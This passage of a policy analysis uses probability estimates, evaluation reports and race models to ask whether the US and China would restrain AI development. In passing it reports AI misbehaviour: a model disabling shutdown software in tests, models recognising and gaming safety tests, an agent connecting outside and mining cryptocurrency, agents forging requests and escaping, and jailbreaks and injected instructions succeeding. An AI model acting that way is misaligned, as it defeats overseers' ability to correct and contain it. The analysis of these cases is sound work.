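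China's binding registration and testing rules for public AI services impose real costs on companies. The main ones have been in force since August 2023. Mint notes that Chinese regulation includes censoring chatbots so that they echo the Party's positions. A government that was racing to develop AI and feared dissent would write much the same rules, so regime control explains them almost entirely. The rules also exempt models that companies keep in-house.

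But the rules show that the Chinese state can stop a company from releasing a product. If its leaders came to fear a particular danger, they would already have officials and forms in place, and companies used to obeying them. An American official who is sure that Chinese leaders are worried should therefore expect more restraint from them than from an equally worried government without such a system.

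Beijing's response to Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds security flaws automatically, is, however, evidence that China is racing. Mint reports that Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the system. A racing government would be more likely to do this than a restrained one, though a restrained one might do it to find the holes in its own software first.

### What American officials have said and required

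Most governments try to sound careful about dangerous technology, but President Trump often hasn't. In September he wrote that the only protection people need from runaway AI is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Los Angeles Times reported. Around the summit later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him in Shenzhen in November opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

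Remarks like these are more believable than reassurance, because a racing government normally wants its rival to relax. An official in Beijing could reasonably believe them. If she thinks there is a 35% chance that a restrained American government would talk like this and a 70% chance that a racing one would, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and her estimate of the probability that the American government is restrained falls from 40% to 25%.

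Trump's posts may instead reflect domestic politics. In them he also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, so he was probably addressing American voters and companies more than Beijing. His other statements on regulation are mixed. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi want regulation. Euronews, however, ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These positions are consistent if he would accept American rules but no international ones, though an official in Beijing can't be sure of that.

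Other American officials have given her more to worry about. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" of AI was that China might get ahead, and two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). In September, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said the labs were free to slow down at any time, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Beijing could read this as a sign that the US government takes accidents seriously, or that it will leave any slowdown to the companies.

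The Associated Press reported that on September 29, four days after the summit ended, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, so it constrains the signatories only as far as breaking it would embarrass them. Companies that wanted to avoid a binding law would have signed it, and so would a president who wanted to show some action before the November elections. If the auditors published their findings, especially about unreleased models, Beijing would learn much more from those reports than from the signatures.

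American state laws are binding. California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The Chinese rules on public services don't cover in-house use. State legislators wrote the California law for Californians, so officials in Beijing have little reason to suspect that it was meant to impress them.

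The law is still weak evidence about the country as a whole. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company that spends billions on chips could easily pay. New York passed a similar law, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Beijing could take the state laws as a sign that many Americans want safer AI, but conclude from the order that their president may prevent it.

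Beijing may also see companies as more closely tied to the government than Americans do. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way would treat an American company's pause, or its recklessness, as stronger evidence about Washington.

### The talks

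The first round of AI talks took place in the United States on September 20, as part of the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Bessent said he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. 信報 reported that the next meeting would be in Shenzhen in about two months. The summit on September 25 produced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November.

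It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but the planned exchange was at working level. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said the governments had confirmed the next round for the 27th, apparently of November. The date comes from this report alone. In Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, published on November 19, a commerce ministry spokesman mentioned meetings on trade and agriculture but no AI round. He was answering a question about trade, so the omission is only slight evidence against the date.

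Even a meeting held on schedule would barely change either side's estimate of the other's AI safety conduct, because both governments wanted calmer trade relations and AI talks inside the trade consultations were an easy way to show goodwill. Four weeks of silence after a missed date would be more worrying, but the dispute over chips might explain that too, since Washington tightened its export rules on November 16. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a lack of guardrails "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine".

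The main reported result of the Shenzhen meeting was an agreement on military AI. Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says that AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

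Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state might keep a human in command of every strike and still never test its commercial models, so the understanding is closer to Patell and Guest's subject than to safety conduct.

The talks could look worse to each government than to outsiders. An American sceptic may suspect that China wants to learn how American laboratories test their models, or to slow down a leader it can't catch. A Chinese sceptic has similar doubts about American testing. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) describes an American government evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as support for export controls and part of a campaign of "threat inflation". A reader who agrees may see an offer to exchange testing methods as another way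 to gather material against Chinese companies.

### How far the record moves each estimate

Two officials can start from the same 40% probability, agree on everything the other government has said and done, and still reach very different estimates. The ratios in the table are illustrative. The first column of numbers is for a reader who thinks the other side probably means well, and the second is for one who thinks a racing state would have produced most of the same evidence.

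| Item | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese record, read in Washington** | | |
| Safety framework and update | 1.3 | 1 |
| Xi's speech | 1.2 | 1 |
| Chen's article | 1.3 | 1 |
| Binding rules on AI services | 1.5 | 1 |
| Push to match Mythos | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Talks with the United States | 1.1 | 1 |
| *Estimate of Chinese restraint* | *64%* | *25%* |
| **American record, read in Beijing** | | |
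| Trump's rejection of guardrails | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Voluntary accord | 1.2 | 1 |
| State laws | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Talks with China | 1.1 | 1 |
| *Estimate of American restraint* | *51%* | *27%* |

The trusting reader in Washington has made at least one mistake, which is to count the framework, the speech and the article as separate evidence when they probably share a cause. If she counts them as one item with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, her estimate drops from 64% to 53%.

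The rest of her optimism comes mostly from the rules on AI services, and 1.5 is too generous for rules that are largely about public opinion and don't cover in-house models. The suspicious reader is too harsh in giving no credit to a regulator that warns its own companies about deceptive AI. With 1.3 for the three statements together, 1.2 for the rules, 0.7 for the push to match Mythos and 1 for the talks, the estimate comes to 42%, which is almost where the official started.

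### Acts that would count for more

Either government could send a better signal than any in the table. Beijing could extend its registration and testing rules to powerful models that companies keep in-house, a step that fear of dissent would not explain. Washington could write the September accord's promises into federal law, with penalties large enough to matter to the companies. A state that intended to race would give up some of the speed and secrecy it wanted by taking either step.

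The incident channel offers an easier test. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Suppose China used it to report a serious failure that the Americans could not have discovered themselves. If the probability of such a report in a given year is 20% for a careful government and 4% for a reckless one, the careful government is five times as likely to make it, and the official's estimate that China is careful would rise from 40% to 77%. She would learn very little if China merely reported an incident already in the news.

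Costly signals can also alarm the people they are meant to reassure. Patell and Guest warn that new American limits on AI-derived weapons might lead adversaries to conclude that such weapons are close. A pause in training carries the same risk, since a rival may wonder what the developers saw that made them stop. The state that pauses could reduce this risk by explaining its reasons, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the explanation unless they could check it.

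## What can be observed of AI developers and their models

Outsiders can gather some evidence about a rival without relying on its government's statements, and this evidence is harder to fake than those statements are. They can try to make a published model misbehave, and they can count safety reports, chips and investments.

### Tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, published its main study of Chinese safeguards on September 30, 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American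 models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI had a motive to find fault, since the commerce secretary presented the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But others found similar weaknesses. The China Media Project, a research group, easily got DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to make anthrax and fentanyl, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max did the same in response to a trick people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. DeepSeek itself acknowledged in its technical papers a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models.

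These results are now about a year old, and CAISI's next reports on Chinese models were mostly about ability. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, for ability and censorship, and CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost. Neither report covers how well the model's safeguards worked.

The newest official test of a Chinese model's safeguards is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the American CAISI published with Britain's AI Security Institute on July 23. The testers asked Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models'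 safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whose safeguards are better.

TechInformed reports in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, as it had already announced it would. A company can't recall published weights, and users can strip out whatever safeguards they contain. The release is better evidence of Moonshot's conduct than the test score, because Moonshot made an irreversible choice after two governments had published their concerns. In Moonshot's favour, the simulated network had no active defenders, and stronger American models were already on sale, though with safeguards.

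A Chinese group has also begun to publish critical tests. Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than earlier versions in several of them. But when it was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

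Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to know it was in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from showing almost no such awareness to showing nearly as much as American models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so passing is becoming weaker evidence of safety, though failing is still informative.

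### Missing reports and poor grades

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked for specific safety results that it could match to a named model. It found them for 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, and only nine of those results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies and acknowledged that the Chinese ones may test in private.

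Chinese companies also disclose little about accidents. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that they must report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He adds that the developer Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that its model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Beijing may therefore know much more about its companies' failures than Washington does.

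Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, interviewed a dozen people, and found no evidence that a Chinese AI agent had escaped onto the wider internet. It did find milder cases, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. An Alibaba-linked agent called ROME connected to an outside machine without being told to and used company computers to mine cryptocurrency, until security systems stopped it. DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests.

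Silence about worse incidents should reassure the official only slightly. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese AI agent has escaped, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it if one had. Hearing nothing lowers her estimate of an escape from 30% to about 26%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks, tries to grade developers in both countries by one standard. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral all failed. Two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba,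 ranked above xAI.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document describing which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers thought these companies' ratings mainly reflected Chinese regulation rather than voluntary effort. The reviewers also relied heavily on public documents, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A secretive company that tested carefully would therefore get a worse grade than it deserved. The official still has good reason to estimate each company separately, because grades differ so much within each country.

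### How fast China is moving

Chinese developers have much less money and computing power than their American competitors. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company. American export controls also keep the best chips out of China.

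Estimates of the resulting gap in ability vary with the measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier in the spring, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI's method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and then finds the values that best fit the results, using:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI's estimate is more believable than the developer's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private.

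In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Such a small percentage can hide a large difference if the tests are easy for both sides. On one science test in CAISI's study, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 90%, but on a private programming test they scored 78% and 44%. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter chip controls and better defences against copying. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. Counting that delay as restraint would be a mistake, because the company would have released the models sooner if it could.

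In March, Kyle Chan argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that China is competing on things other than building the most capable model. In his testimony, he says Chinese developers concentrate on making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots, cars and factories. He says Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen the whole economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

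Chan's description is convincing, but he also says that Chinese companies pursue efficiency largely because they lack chips. Their current behaviour therefore doesn't show what they would do with more chips. The shortage may not last, because China is running what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make its own. Some companies do aim to build the most advanced AI. Mint reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

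Chinese developers haven't shown much interest in slowing down either. Led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, they released 16 models in one month this autumn, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer dismissed American calls for a slower pace, saying he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

Publishing weights fits this pattern of competing for users. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called this a deliberate state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. Both explanations are commercial or political, so publishing weights is weak evidence that a company wants outsiders to check its safety, even though it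 lets them do so.

### The dispute over copying

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against American models. Beijing called the claims unfounded, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of wanting a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

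The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is indeed common, but the American agencies complained about unauthorised access. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its account records. Three American agencies later made similar accusations but may have relied partly on the American companies' data, so the official shouldn't treat their notice as fully independent confirmation.

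It is also unclear how much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. The House report says much of it does, while Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and points to original work in Chinese research papers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's uneven abilities fit the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude would get few examples of hacking, and Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at most other things. But a model would show the same pattern if its developer had spent less effort on hacking.

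If the accusations are true, the company is willing to break a competitor's rules to catch up, but they don't show whether it tests what it builds. They also matter for an American pause, because a developer that learns from American models would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would nearly double without such learning, which gives a rough idea of the effect.

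### American accidents and pauses, seen from Beijing

An official in Beijing has more accidents to study. Hugging Face was attacked in July, and in September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator said on September 1 that such escapes showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", without naming the companies or their countries.

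If the Beijing official counted known escapes in each country to judge whose developers can contain their agents, she would penalise the Americans for being ahead and for being more open. An escape requires a capable agent as well as a careless developer, and American agents are more capable. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers might need to advance further before they had such cases. The American accidents also became public partly because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, although no comprehensive federal rule required it.

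OpenAI's pauses in training are evidence of caution. The company announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September it paused training of its latest models after agents had probed US government websites. But a careless company might also have stopped, because agents that attack outsiders lead to investigations and are hard to sell.

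The two kinds of evidence can cancel each other out. In an invented example, the Beijing official starts with a 40% probability that a leading American developer is careful. She thinks a careful developer has a 15% chance of an escape in a year, and a careless one 30%, so the escape lowers her estimate to 25%. If she also thinks a careful developer has an 80% chance of pausing after an escape, and a careless one 40%, the pause raises her estimate back to 40%.

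Anthropic's postponement in November is better evidence of care because, by the company's account, it did not follow an accident. But six weeks is a short delay compared with the American lead.

The Beijing official would also notice that American promises and conduct have moved in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute found that by June, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain dangers. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Two of the four then paused anyway within six months. The weaker pledges could mean the companies wanted to race, or that they would stop if others did, as in a Stag Hunt. She may suspect another motive, since Chinese researchers and state media have said a slowdown could simply preserve the American lead.

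### Racing, following or cautious

The Washington official can sort this evidence by how well it fits each of three hypotheses about China's leading developers. They may be racing to build the most advanced models at the expense of safety. They may be quickly matching American products at low cost, with little safety work. Or they may be cautious, running serious tests that outsiders don't see.

Suppose she gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. She puts the probability of seeing so few published tests at 90% if the companies are racing or following, and 40% if they are cautious. She treats low spending, distillation and open weights as one piece of evidence, because a shortage of chips could explain all three. She puts the probability of that evidence at 40% if they are racing, 70% if they are following and 30% if they are cautious. Multiplying the probabilities for each hypothesis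 and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 32% for racing, 57% for following and 11% for caution.

Suppose the chance that the companies hold back over the next year is 5% if they are racing, 20% if they are following and 80% if they are cautious. Her estimate of Chinese restraint then falls from 35% to about 22%. All these inputs are guesses, but she is probably right to lower her estimate. The evidence fits following fast better than racing or caution, and it counts against caution more than it counts for racing.

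It would help her more to see how the companies respond when their situation changes.

| What happens | If racing | If following fast | If cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced chips arrive | Most go to very large training runs | Most go to serving customers and matching American products | Testing grows along with training |
| American developers pause | Chinese companies speed up to overtake | Progress slows as there is less to copy | They pause too, or use the time to test |
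| A model fails a serious safety test | The company uses it in-house anyway | The company adds a quick fix and releases it | The company delays it |
| A company promises safety spending | Staff and chips go elsewhere | It buys just enough to satisfy regulators | It hires testers who can stop a release |

Outsiders could see some of this in chip purchases, job advertisements and release dates. Z.ai is a useful company to watch because its founder promised both self-improving AI and expensive safety research. If only the self-improving AI appears, the company is probably racing. A developer's response to a failed test would be the most informative observation in the table, but it is also the easiest to hide.

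### What the outside evidence leaves out

Every model test described here, including Fangcun's, used a model that outsiders could access, so none covers the models that companies keep in-house. Weak safeguards on a public model don't prove that a company is careless with its internal ones, because it may consider the public model harmless and save its careful testing for a stronger one.

A company's conduct is also distinct from its government's policy. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Beijing may have approved the release or simply not objected. The government doesn't seem to have had a strong testing body of its own to consult. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that as of June 2025 China's counterpart to the British and American institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear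 set up to test frontier models. This may have changed since.

Chinese developers have probably not yet faced the hardest choice, which is whether to stop when their own system is the most dangerous one in the world and stopping might lose them the lead. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs may see more dangerous things than people at Chinese ones. A Chinese company's record with weaker systems is therefore a poor guide to what it would do at the frontier. The American companies weakened their pledges as their systems became more capable, and Chinese companies might do the same. But a follower can learn from the leader's accidents before its own systems can cause similar ones.

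The official may soon see whether Chinese developers have learned from them. If Chinese systems are four to nine months behind, they could match the hacking ability of OpenAI's July agents between November 2026 and April 2027, or somewhat later if those agents used unreleased models. If a company then tightened its test environments or delayed publishing the weights, that could be a sign of learning, because no Chinese developer has yet had much reason to do either.

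## From the estimate to decisions on surveillance and espionage

After reading the speeches, laws and model tests, the official in Washington still can't tell whether Chinese developers will hold back. She can act on the estimate she has, or first ask for more information from satellites, inspectors or spies. Each source has drawbacks, so she needs to know how much the information would improve her decision.

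### What it is worth to know

The *value of information* is how much better a person expects her decision to turn out if she gets the information before deciding. If nothing she could learn from it would change what she does, the information has no value for that decision.

In the one-move game, with winning worth 1 and a danger of 20%, the payoffs were 0 for mutual restraint, −1.8 for a mutual race, −1.0 for racing alone and −2.6 for holding back alone. Suppose the official gives Chinese restraint a probability of 40%. Her two choices are then worth:

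racing: 0.4 × (−1.0) + 0.6 × (−1.8) = −1.48

holding back: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−2.6) = −1.56

She would race, by a small margin. Now suppose she could learn China's choice before making her own. She would hold back if China did and race if China did:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1.8) = −1.08

Perfect knowledge improves her expected result from −1.48 to −1.08, so it is worth 0.40, or two-fifths of the value of winning the race.

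Real sources make mistakes, so suppose a source reports China's choice correctly 80% of the time, whether China restrains itself or races. A report of restraint has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her estimate from 40% to 73%, which is above the 44% trust threshold, so she holds back. A report of racing lowers her estimate to 14%, so she races. The source raises her expected payoff by about 0.22.

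| Estimate of Chinese restraint | Choice without more information | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of a source that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | 0.05 | 0 |
| 22% | Race | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 40% | Race | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 67% | Hold back | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 90% | Hold back | 0.08 | 0 |

The source's information is most valuable when the official's estimate is near the trust threshold, where she is most torn between racing and holding back. If her estimate is 5%, a report of restraint from this source would raise it only to 17%, and she would still race. If it is 90%, a report of racing would lower it only to 69%, and she would still hold back. To change her decision, a single source would have to be accurate about 94% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

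But the official calculates these values from her own estimate, which may be wrong. If she puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 5% because she has a fixed image of the enemy, she will conclude that a source that is 80% accurate is useless and decline to pay for it. Officials whose estimates most need correcting may therefore see little reason to seek more evidence. An agency can guard against this by calculating the value at several starting estimates, including those of officials who disagree with its director.

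Insurance also makes information less valuable. With the payoffs the official used for insured restraint, where mutual restraint was worth 10, an 80% accurate source is worth 1.16 when her estimate is 40% and she can choose only between full restraint and racing. If she can also choose insured restraint, the source is worth only 0.08, because that option does fairly well whether the rival shows restraint or races. Spending on the ability to resume quickly might therefore do more good than spending the same amount on spies.

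Besides information about China, the official could use information about the danger itself, which American researchers could study in their own laboratories. Suppose her 20% estimate of the danger is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 10% and 30%. At a 40% estimate of Chinese restraint, she should race if the danger is 10% and hold back if it is 30%. Learning which is right would be worth about 0.19, almost as much as the 80% source.

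### What the calculation leaves out

These figures apply only if information is free and China's choice is fixed. In practice, China may catch the spy and react. Suppose that China, if it had been holding back, would then start racing, and that the official would find out in time to race too. Mutual restraint, worth 0, would become a mutual race, worth −1.8. At a 40% estimate, capture would reduce her payoff by about 0.64 on average, so the 80% source is worth using only if the chance of capture is below about 35%.

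An official has more to lose by spying on a rival she thinks is probably careful. If she estimates a 70% chance that the rival is careful, the source would be worth only 0.05 and capture would mean a loss of 1.12, so she should not accept a risk of capture above about 5%.

China might also discover the source and feed it false reports. If a racing China could make the source report restraint 80% of the time, a report of restraint would be equally likely whether China was racing or not. An official who knew this would ignore the source, but one who still trusted it would sometimes hold back while China raced. Her expected result would then be −1.54, slightly worse than the −1.48 she could get with no source.

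Finally, China may change course after the report. If a source takes six months to confirm what a company did with one model, the information may not help predict what the company does with the next.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

So far the official has been asking about China's choice, but spies and satellites more often provide evidence of capability. Learning how capable a rival is can change how careful both sides are.

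*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. When µ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

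Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each wins half the time. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than losing. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ / (2e)

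If that figure is above 1, both teams are completely safe. Armstrong and his colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
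| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but governments know something about their own programmes, so the relevant columns are the last two. In the second and fourth rows, learning about the rival makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when that capability is low, whereas a team that also knows its rival's takes large risks whenever the rival is close behind, even if both are highly capable. In the third row, knowing about the rival reduces the danger, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues note occurs when enmity and the importance of skill are both low enough.

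In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is:

chance of winning = e^(m × k) / (e^(m × k) + e^(m × rival's k))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

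In the model, learning each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind can't catch up by cutting corners and the one ahead doesn't need to. States that discover they are close reduce safety sharply. When decisiveness (m) is low, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge makes the race safer. When it is high, the second can be stronger. In the main example, public knowledge starts to make the race more dangerous when m reaches about 6.

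In the limiting case where the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader's safety equals its capability lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.9 can be completely safe, while one with a lead of 0.09 has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

A race can become more decisive as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer of what a bomb required. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this made the race more decisive and encouraged them to take more risks. Intelligence about a rival's capability may therefore make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end. An official who expects self-improving AI to turn a small lead into a permanent one already believes the race is highly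 decisive.

The paper's other historical examples support the theory less well. It treats the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as a dangerous response to uncertainty about a rival. But the danger there came from having more missiles, while the model is about states that build a new technology carelessly.

Neither model fits espionage exactly. In the public case, both states know both capabilities, but a successful spy informs only one side, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future research. Both models are also about learning capability, but the official mainly wants to learn about safety conduct. Evidence that Chinese systems are safe would lower her trust threshold, so she has good reason to ask for reports on testing before performance. However, a leaked safety test usually includes information about both.

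### Looking for an attack already presumed

An agency's findings depend on what its leaders tell it to look for. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to look for these preparations. Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights on late at night in government offices and unusual drives for blood donors.

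Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for signs of one, and an officer who reported nothing unusual could expect to look lazy. So they reported signs, and their reports made Moscow more anxious.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 20 independent signs, each with a 15% chance of appearing in a given month if an attack is being prepared and a 10% chance if not. In a normal month, two appear. Each sign that appears has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each of the 18 that don't has a ratio of about 0.94. Together they give a ratio of 0.80, so the month is slight evidence that no attack is being prepared. If officers report only the two signs that appeared, the ratio is 2.25. An analyst who starts with a 10% estimate that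 an attack is being prepared would reach 56% after three months of such reports, but would fall to about 5% with the full record.

In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, and some think the danger of war was small. But leaders who feared an attack had built a system that was very likely to find signs of one.

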